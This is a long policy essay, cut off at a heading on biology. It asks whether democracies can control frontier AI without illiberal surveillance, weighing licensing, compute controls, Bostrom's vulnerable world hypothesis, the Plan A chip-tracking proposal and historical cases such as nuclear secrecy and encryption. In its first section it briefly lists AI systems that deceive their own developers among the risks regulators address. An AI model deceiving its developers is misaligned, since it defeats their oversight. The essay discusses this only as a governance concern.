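# Can a democracy control AI development? Licensing, compute controls and the cost to liberal institutions

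## What does it mean for a democracy to control AI development?

A democracy controls AI development when it sets binding public rules on who may build, release or use advanced artificial intelligence, and on what conditions. Until recently, developers mostly made such rules for themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, and that most risk management was still voluntary. By December 2026, the United States government was in effect approving advanced models before their release, though no statute required this approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would give a regulator the legal power to block dangerous models.

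Controlling AI development is awkward for a democracy because such development consists largely of activities that democracies protect, such as research, publishing and running a business. Yet citizens also expect the state to prevent the kinds of dangers that concern advocates of control. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and systems that deceive their own developers. It adds that people still disagree about how to measure these risks and when they will arise.

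### Who builds the models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few developers that train them. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights until the model's output improves. Compute is the computing power this takes, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Our World in Data. Training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

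The seven largest models on that count all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The ranking is probably incomplete, because about half of the notable models have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest. Anthropic is also missing from the top seven, even though *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks its Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models.

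Few companies can afford to join this group. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. The hardware is also concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. This concentration is encouraging for a would-be regulator, because a few companies with very large facilities are easy to find.

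Open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, are less encouraging. The term is broader than "open source", which also requires openness about how the model was made. None of the sixteen notable open-weight releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for its training data. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall weights once a developer has published them. Raschka measures how far open models lag by looking up when a closed model first reached the same benchmark score. At the start of December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla had estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores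 earlier with private models, in which case the real gap is wider.

### Research, training, release and use

A government can step in at four points in a model's life, and different freedoms are at stake at each.

Control of research means limits on what people may investigate, publish or tell one another. These limits affect free speech and academic freedom, and they can apply even to a graduate student who will never train a large model.

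Controls on training apply to companies that are about to use a very large number of chips. They mostly restrict economic freedom, which democracies routinely limit for factories and banks. They also affect privacy if officials enforce them by monitoring what people do on rented computers.

At release, the developer wants to offer a finished model through a website or publish its weights. Releasing a model looks more like publishing a book than running an industrial plant, so developers can raise free-speech objections. The decision on release also determines which tools everyone else may have.

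Control of use affects by far the most people. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. Rules on use can also reach far into ordinary life. In 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required impact assessments for AI involved in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, a small business might have had to write an assessment before posting a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm would select who saw it.

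This suggests regulating the few developers who train large models and leaving users alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan come close to that position. They argue that some dangerous tendencies develop during training, and that users have little ability to detect them. A developer may also use a powerful model internally without ever releasing it, so a rule that applies on release would not cover it. They would therefore place duties on the company itself, for example on any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing such systems. But they concede that this would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier. Governments might then try to limit the use and possession of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such limits would pose serious risks to personal liberty, and doubt that they would work without close cooperation between countries.

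### The options, from lightest to heaviest

- Disclosure: developers must publish or report their safety plans, test results and accidents.
- Liability: developers may release what they like, but pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.
- Registration and audit: developers must tell the state what they are building and let independent auditors check it.
- Licensing: nobody may train or release a covered model until a public authority approves.
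- Control of compute: the state tracks or restricts the chips and data centres that large training runs need.
- Secrecy of research: the state classifies certain findings and forbids researchers to share them.
- Prohibition: the law bans a class of systems, or a line of research, outright.
- State ownership: the government builds frontier models itself or takes over the companies that do.

The order is approximate. A duty to report large chip purchases is less burdensome than a strict licence, and a narrow ban on one kind of experiment might affect fewer people than either.

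Legislators also mix the options. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, combined disclosure with liability. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against disasters with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, combined risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, a revised version would also have let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act went further and proposed licensing, with approval required before release, Hashim and colleagues reported.

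People who want some regulation disagree about whether the lightest controls are enough. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). The signatories argued that when disclosure is voluntary, companies reveal only what they choose to, and asked for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider some disclosure requirements prudent but decline to endorse anything stricter.

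### When is a measure illiberal?

Liberal democracy has several parts, and a policy can damage one without damaging the others. Voters can remove the government in free elections. Individuals hold rights that a majority cannot vote away. Independent courts can overrule officials. The legislature, executive and courts divide power between them, so none can act alone for long. People may inquire, publish and criticise without official permission, which is how voters and judges find out whether the government is right. For example, a popular law that ended private correspondence would be illiberal even if free elections continued.

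A state measure counts as illiberal, in the sense used from here on, if it fails any one of five tests:

1. It rests on a published general law, which applies to everyone in the same position.
2. It is necessary and proportionate: no milder measure would do the job, and the burden fits the danger.
3. An independent body, normally a court, can review and overturn it.
4. It does not monitor people without specific grounds for suspecting them.
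5. It has a fixed limit in time or scope.

Each of the five tests resembles tests in existing law. For instance, European human-rights judges ask whether a restriction has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. No court applies all five together.

Two imaginary statutes can serve as examples. The first requires a permit for every data centre above a stated size. The second lets the police search the computer of every AI researcher in the country without a warrant, and it has no end date.

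| Test | Permit for a large data centre | Search of every researcher's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Published general law | Passes: the statute states the size | Passes, if the legislature enacts it openly |
| Necessity and proportionality | Passes, if dangerous training needs very large sites | Fails: hardly any of these people could train a frontier model |
| Independent review | Passes, if a rejected applicant can go to court | Fails: no judge examines the grounds first |
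| No monitoring without specific grounds | Passes: inspectors look at a building | Fails: the police suspect nobody in particular |
| Fixed limit | Passes: small sites fall outside it | Fails: it covers a whole profession indefinitely |

Whether an instrument passes these tests depends little on its name and more on how it is drafted. The example above is an easy one, and small changes would reverse its results. If officials granted permits by telephone, on criteria they never published, the permit would fail the test of published law and probably the test of review. A search of one engineer's computer would pass all five tests if a judge had issued a warrant based on evidence that the engineer had copied her employer's model weights.

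*AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raises two complications. Private companies in open societies already impose terms on their users that would seem draconian from a state, and a government could exploit this by having companies monitor people for it. But a law that orders a cloud provider to monitor its customers is still a state measure, so the five tests apply to it just as they would to the police.

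The essay also argues that liberty depends on a capable state. It borrows the economists Acemoglu and Robinson's image of a narrow corridor between despotism, which results when society is too weak, and a state too weak to protect its citizens. If that is right, refusing all control of AI is not necessarily the liberal choice.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Necessity is the hardest of the five tests to apply, because it depends on facts about danger that may not be known yet. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. His short version, quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), is that "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that late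 control fails because people have adjusted their behaviour to the technology and groups with an interest in its survival have formed around it. A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter has many suppliers, investors and customers who would lose from a halt.

In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned governments that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. But acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work, according to Bengio and colleagues.

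The dilemma is harder for a liberal state. If it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, it will struggle to show that a restriction is necessary, and judges may strike it down for good reason. If it waits for proof, mild measures may no longer be enough, and stronger ones may fail the tests on proportionality or monitoring.

Collingridge thought governments could still act despite this dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his answers to it. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, avoid depending on a few very large units, and above all prefer decisions they can correct later. A statute that expires unless legislators renew it on fresh evidence fits that advice and also satisfies the fifth test. Publishing a model's weights largely conflicts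 with the advice, because no later decision can undo it. This is a reason to check models before release, but not a conclusive one, because people also lose out when useful systems arrive late.

Three questions remain. Can a democracy bind its own AI developers while passing all five tests? Which instrument would it use, given that the options range from a published safety plan to a nationalised laboratory? And whom would it have to control abroad, when a Chinese model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best models American companies sell?

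## Must effective control be illiberal?

Some people think any control of AI strong enough to work would have to be illiberal, mainly because the state would have to monitor people it has no reason to suspect. One well-known argument, which applies to dangerous inventions in general, is that if anyone can cause a catastrophe, the state may have to watch everyone. Another is that a pause on AI that must hold everywhere for decades may need something like a world government.

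### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He thinks humanity was lucky that physics turned out that way.

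The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

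- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them "the apocalyptic residual".

The argument for mass surveillance then goes roughly like this:

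1. Some future technology may let individuals or small groups cause a catastrophe with materials that are available everywhere.
2. Some people would use it whatever the penalty, so deterrence is not enough.
3. The state must therefore stop nearly every attempt before it succeeds.
4. The state does not know in advance who will make an attempt, so it has to monitor everyone.
5. A single country that refuses to do this endangers all the others, so some global authority must be able to compel it.

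The state would have to stop nearly every attempt. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each of them tries once and the police stop 99%, about 80 attacks succeed. That might be too many if the weapons are bombs that can each destroy a city, and even one success would be too many with a pathogen that could kill billions.

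Changing people's motives would not help much either. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of willing attackers might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new technology would require one attacker or thousands. A halving is only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is a tenth of the uncertainty if the plausible range spans three orders and a twentieth if it spans six.

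Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck as an example of what sufficient monitoring might look like. Its cameras and microphones upload continuously, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and anything suspicious goes to a human officer who can send the police or a drone. The system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom writes that a country that refused to adopt adequate safeguards because its constitution protects privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community".

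Bostrom does not conclude that anyone should build such a system. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because he considers them well known, but he accepts that even an unused surveillance system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He thinks the argument justifies only a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA so that people need not own the machines.

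But he doubts that governments can safely wait for clear evidence before doing more, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while instructions for mass destruction could spread online within days. This is a severe case of Collingridge's dilemma. A democracy would have to build an extremely illiberal surveillance system when it was least able to show that the system was necessary.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable to easy mass destruction and pointed to the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. The disagreement is hard to settle because no black ball has turned up yet, which is what both sides would expect until the first one did.

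### The argument from an indefinite pause

The second argument comes from a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether to pause it. Scott Alexander summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The participants broadly agreed that a working pause would involve governments banning the training of models above a certain size, enforcing the ban at home by monitoring high-performance chips, and refusing to export those chips to countries that did not join.

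One participant, Matthew Barnett, worried that such a pause might never end. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so a pause that ends only on proof could go on indefinitely.
2. A country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, so the pause has to hold everywhere. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, and there the reward for defecting is much smaller.
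3. Chips become cheaper and training becomes more efficient, so the authorities have to control smaller and smaller computers, and eventually the exchange of research ideas too.
4. Keeping this up for many decades would probably take a global police state.

Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) puts the fall in the price of chip computation at 30% a year. At that rate, a tax that made chips ten times as expensive would lose its whole effect in about six and a half years, unless the controls also slowed progress in chips.

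Alexander accepts much of this but thinks it is "silly to worry about world dictatorships". He argues that international agreements usually fail because governments do not sign them or because they do not work. He also argues that many voters dislike AI enough to support a ban but would stop supporting it once it interfered with their laptops. If he is right, a pause would collapse long before it turned into a police state. This is a serious objection to an indefinite pause, but it is different from Barnett's.

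Alexander also doubts that people are good at predicting which bans need a police state. He suggests that nobody a century ago would have believed California could more or less stop home building without a police state. The comparison is limited, because houses are hard to hide and California does not need to stop other states from building them.

Temporary bans sometimes become permanent, as Barnett pointed out. The ban on nuclear tests above ground began as a moratorium. But that ban did not require anyone to monitor private citizens, because a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is impossible to miss. How intrusive a ban has to be depends on what people would have to do to break it and whether anyone would notice, at least as much as on how long it lasts.

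### Which kind of danger is AI?

"Easy nukes" is only one of the four kinds of vulnerability that Bostrom describes, and the others call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | What might help | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1, "easy nukes" | Many people are able to cause mass destruction | Preventive policing, and global governance if some states refuse | A model that anyone can copy helps amateurs to make a pathogen |
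| Type-2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something disastrous | Global governance | Developers race to launch a very powerful system before it is safe |
| Type-2b, "worse global warming" | A great many actors each do a little damage | Ordinary enforcement after the fact, and agreement between states | Many firms each automate slightly more than is safe |
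| Type-0, "surprising strangelets" | People proceed in good faith and turn out to be wrong | Caution and risk assessment, with limited effect | Developer and regulator both misjudge a new model |

In a footnote, Bostrom gives an example of an AI race that is of the "safe first strike" type. A leading developer may have to choose between launching a superintelligent system too early and losing the lead to someone less careful. There are only a few such developers, and the danger comes from their incentives. Bostrom doubts that domestic surveillance would help much with dangers of this type. He thinks it might even make them worse, since states with more control over their populations have historically been able to fight bigger wars. His reasoning therefore supports controlling the training of frontier models through agreements between governments, which would not require people to wear surveillance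 tags.

The case for watching everyone applies to AI when many people already have access to a dangerous capability. This could happen if a developer published the weights of a model that gave real help with biological weapons, or if training such a model became cheap. The later the state acts, therefore, the more people it would have to watch, from a handful of companies before training to anyone with a suitable computer after an open release.

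It also matters whether control has to prevent something forever or only delay it. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends Plan A, the most detailed current proposal, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, because most are in enormous data centres and inspectors could trace the rest through sales records.

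A success rate of 98.5% would be hopeless against "easy nukes", because 120 of the 8,000 attackers would get through, but it may be good enough for a delay. Whoever held the missing 1.5% of chips would have far less computing power than today's leaders, and the delay would succeed as long as they could not reach superintelligence before it ended. Because a delay can tolerate some evasion, the controls that enforce it can leave many people alone.

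Delay has its own problems. Hardware keeps improving during a pause, so companies may be able to train much larger models as soon as it ends, and a sudden jump is probably more dangerous than steady progress. A delay also can't last very long. In 2023, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that when he adjusted a forecasting tool to severely limit everyone's computing power, the latest he could get it to predict transformative AI was 2070, instead of 2040. A few decades could still be valuable if people used them to learn how to make AI safe. Barnett was willing to consider licensing instead of a pause.

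### Watching data centres instead of people

Supporters of compute controls answer the surveillance objection by saying that they want to inspect buildings. Under Plan A, factories that make AI chips, companies that buy them and data centres that house them would register with the government and submit to inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and have to be able to prove which code they were running. Eventually either government would be able to halt the chips remotely.

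On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares these rules to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. The factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax also register and accept inspections, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients but has not produced a dystopia. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and take the chip industry from an average regulatory burden to about the 95th percentile among American industries. (His own first estimate was the 75th. A chip expert and an AI model gave higher ones.)

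The rules would not cover ordinary computers, at least at first. A single Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI, costs about $40,000, and consumer chips are a poor substitute because linking large numbers of them is slow and inefficient. The largest successful training run spread over many locations has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

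From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* attacks a 2023 proposal for regulating frontier AI as a "crackdown", but concedes that rules aimed at AI and hardware companies at least leave out normal users. It still warns that regulators would later press those companies into censoring people.

One weakness of the reply is that much of the technology does not exist yet. *Introducing Plan A* describes equipment for monitoring data centres as one or two years from being ready. Alexander also admits that remote halting may not be ready in time, in which case governments would have to use cruder switches. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists ideas from a 2024 report, including "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", which would let a regulator check what sort of job a chip is doing without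 reading the customer's data. If engineers cannot make that work, a government in a hurry might read the data instead. It might do so even if they can, since the private version is harder to build and gives officials less information.

AI chips are harder to inspect than nuclear fuel. Chips in the same building can train a dangerous model, serve a chatbot or simulate the weather, so an inspector has to learn something about what the customers are doing. A nuclear inspector who knows that a reactor is making electricity does not need to know what anyone does with it.

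The boundary between AI chips and ordinary computers may not last either. As training becomes more efficient, a given capability needs less compute, so rules that cover only large data centres will miss more of the training. Plan A allows for this. If the output of consumer hardware were on course to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth, governments might tax it, cap it or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander is right that none of these measures would involve looking inside anyone's laptop, but they would extend the controls from a few dozen companies to a product that almost everyone buys. Inspecting data centres looks compatible with liberal institutions for some years, but it may not always be.

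Plan A would also ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander counts as a real loss of freedom. Nobody would search private computers for existing models. This protects privacy, but chip rules would do nothing about a dangerous model already in circulation, and the government would have to try to control its use instead.

Monitoring people is much harder to avoid at that stage, and AI companies already do some of it. In February 2026 a gunman in Canada killed eight people. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company decided not to because it saw no credible or imminent plan. Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when they should report users to the police. Alexander cites the case to show that people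 already live with more surveillance than chip rules would add. This is a fair point about consistency, but existing surveillance does not make further surveillance acceptable.

### Do illiberal states control AI better?

If effective control required illiberal measures, one might expect a state that uses them freely to be ahead in controlling AI. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have been binding national rules since August 2023. They apply to services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

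Many of the duties concern what a model may generate. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out obscenity, false information and content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Other duties would be familiar in a democracy, such as preventing discrimination, respecting copyright and not collecting unnecessary personal data. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If users break the law, the provider must act against them, for example by suspending their service, and must keep records and report them too.

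Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the state. Inspectors can require providers to explain their training data and how their algorithms work. Penalties range from a warning to suspension of the service, with prosecution for crimes. Formally, this is a filing system, although the Measures allow other laws to require a permit.

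A national standard from 2025 supports the filings by setting requirements for training data and model safety. It too is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion, as the translation in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) shows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that it is unclear how far the stricter parts can be enforced, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

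The Measures do poorly by the standards of a liberal state. They are a published general rule, but they provide no appeal to an independent court, make companies report their users to the government, and have no expiry date despite being called "interim". Yet they place no limit on how capable a model may be. The Chinese central government exempted companies and research institutions that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company could train the most powerful model in the world and use it internally without filing anything under the Measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan identified the same gap in Western rules that apply only when a model is released.

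China may not have tried to limit AI capability. Kyle Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI to speed up a wide range of industries and services, not to build artificial general intelligence. A government with that goal has little reason to cap what models can do, so its record is little evidence of how well it could enforce a cap.

China would have an advantage in controlling open-weight models. Most of them come from Chinese companies, and Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that a Chinese ban on producing them would be effective, whereas an American ban on hosting them would not. But China would have this advantage because the developers are inside its borders, and the United States is in the same position with OpenAI and Anthropic.

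## How have democracies controlled dangerous technologies before?

Some democratic controls on dangerous technologies have lasted for decades. The table below compares five American cases. Nuclear energy has two rows because the government had more success controlling materials than information.

| Case | What the state controlled | Input or permission | Actors | Visibility | Freedom it cost | Did it hold? |
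|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear materials, from 1946 | Uranium, plutonium, reactors | State ownership, later licences | Few | High: large plants | Private ownership | Yes at home, but other states built bombs |
| Nuclear information, from 1946 | Nearly all data on weapons and reactors | Security clearance | Few at first, then anyone who could piece it together | Low | Speech, research | Partly, perhaps as a delay |
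| Encryption, until 2000 | Strong encryption products | Export licence | A few firms, later programmers everywhere | High for products on sale, low for free software | Privacy, speech, trade | For about forty years |
| Medicines, from 1938 | Sale of new drugs | Approval before sale | Many firms, all identifiable | High: trials, prescriptions | Access to unapproved drugs | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Certain experiments | Research grants | A small field, mostly in universities | Fairly high: grants, published results | Academic freedom, for a time | Yes, with looser rules later |
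| Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | Experiments on three kinds of virus | Research grants | 21 projects | High if federally funded | Academic freedom, narrowly | Yes, for federal grants |

In general, government control lasted where people needed a scarce material, a grant or permission to sell, and failed where they could copy what the government wanted to restrict. There are exceptions, and five cases from one country are a small sample.

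### Nuclear energy

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the U.S. government a monopoly over the materials for a nuclear bomb. A new civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and almost every plant that could produce them. Private owners received compensation. The Commission could give small amounts of these materials to researchers and hospitals, but never enough for a weapon.

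The Act also covered information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the materials for them, or using those materials to generate power, unless the Commission had cleared the data for publication. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that such data are "born classified", or secret from the moment they exist, even if the person who produced them has never worked for the government. An early draft of the bill would have restricted technical information and left basic science free, but legislators found it hard to separate the two, so they restricted both.

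People who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. In practice, the Commission often relied on requests. In 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies gave up private research on enriching uranium in centrifuges after the Commission asked them to. The information rules do badly on the five tests for liberal measures because they covered much more than weapons and had no end date.

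Congress loosened the system in 1954, when industry wanted to build power stations. Companies could own reactors under licence, and officials could declassify data unless publication posed an "undue risk". In 1974 Congress split up the Commission, partly to separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it.

The best evidence that such secrecy worked comes from before the Act. In 1940, American scientists voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

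But the absence of published research could also reveal that the work was secret. According to the House Committee on Government Operations in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, looked through foreign journals in early 1942 and found nothing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

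The historian Alex Wellerstein told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that access to written information rarely explains which countries get nuclear weapons, and that cost, politics, treaties and sabotage matter more (D'Agostino, 2021). According to World History Encyclopedia's review of his book *Restricted Data*, the main bottleneck for the Soviet programme was finding uranium. It was also hard to keep the design from a determined amateur. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, describes how Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, worked out the design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and encyclopedia articles. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from printing the result, but gave up when similar information appeared elsewhere.

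Wellerstein thinks it reasonable, though hard to prove, that secrecy slows countries down and gives diplomats more time. He also thinks secrecy seriously harmed democracy. Most Americans had no idea how large the nuclear stockpile had become, and a very small number of people made decisions that affected hundreds of millions.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. The first comparison is useful because chips and fissile material are both scarce and hard to make. But government ownership of all plutonium in 1946 took little from ordinary businesses, whereas private companies already own AI chips and use them for many harmless purposes.

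Model weights have no good nuclear equivalent. Wellerstein says that a bomb design is of little use without a huge industrial effort, but that the code of a computer virus "is the final technology". Weights are much closer to the virus, because someone who steals them still needs hardware to run the model but can skip the expensive training. Secrecy could therefore achieve more for weights than it did for bomb designs, and a single leak would do more damage.

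### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It was almost entirely a military technology until the 1970s, when academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted power over this research similar to the government's power over atomic data. A committee that the NSA had hoped would recommend legal restraints proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) calls the attempt "a dramatic failure", though Whitfield Diffie was one of the inventors of public-key cryptography and campaigned against the controls.

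Export controls worked much better. The law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence for each foreign sale and had to name the customer. The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, because a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and producing a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive. In 1992 the government agreed to speed up approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month.

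The Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993, was meant to allow strong encryption while preserving the government's ability to listen in. Manufacturers would put the chip in telephones, and two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, which they would release to police who had lawful authorisation. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, by the computer scientist Matt Blaze, describes the offer as a carrot next to the stick of arms control, because companies could freely export products that used the system.

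*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history sympathetic to the Clipper chip's opponents, reports that only two of 320 public comments on the plan were positive. In a March 1994 poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. A few months later, Blaze showed that a user could disable the government's access while keeping the chip's strong encryption.

Meanwhile, free software was making the export rules look absurd. Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, an email encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for years and then dropped the case. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not object. The State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a book containing encryption code, but not a disk with the same code. The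 researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court as a restriction on speech.

The government raised the limit to 56 bits in 1998. In September 1999 it announced it would largely drop limits on key length. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) then allowed companies to export any encryption product to non-government customers in all destinations.

The retreat had other causes besides copying. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four common explanations for why the Clipper approach failed: public knowledge of cryptography, constitutional challenges, disagreement in Congress and industry's fear of losing foreign business. It adds that earlier research had done little to establish how much each one mattered. A 1998 study that Kehl and colleagues cite projected that export controls would cost the American economy $35–95 billion over five years.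 Diffie and Landau also mention that the armed forces wanted to buy cheap commercial software with good security, which companies had little reason to make under the old rules.

Open-weight models resemble Zimmermann's program in that nobody can recall them. The main difference is that a single programmer could write an encryption program, whereas training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips. The government objected to encryption mainly because it could no longer read people's messages, and the public had good reason to want that privacy. People may be more willing to accept controls on a model that helps to make biological weapons.

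### Medicines

American drug law grew out of disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days if the agency did not object. Then thalidomide, which the FDA had not approved, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. In 1962 Congress required companies to provide evidence that new drugs worked and to wait for the agency's approval before selling them.

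Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the FDA's drug approval system depends on combining compulsory tests with a veto. The veto gives companies a reason to carry out the tests properly. Companies make most of their profit from their newest drugs, so even a successful company will soon need FDA approval again and wants to keep the agency's good opinion. Insurers also help, because they generally pay only for recognised products from licensed providers.

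The main drawback of FDA drug approval is delay. The median time to approve an ordinary new drug application fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months by 2001, after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The agency now aims to decide within ten months of accepting an ordinary application, or six months for a priority one. These times exclude clinical trials, which usually take years and which Carpenter and Ezell consider the larger burden. Some patients die while they wait, which is why AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988. The agency later created faster routes for drugs against serious diseases.

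Frontier developers are quite like drug companies in that there are few of them, everyone knows who they are, and they always have another product coming. This is one reason people have proposed an FDA for AI. But drug regulators usually know what harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they will occur. Nobody has a comparable list of harms to look for in a general-purpose model. A drug company also earns almost nothing from a drug until it can sell it, while an AI company can benefit from an unreleased model by using it in its own research.

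### Experiments in biology

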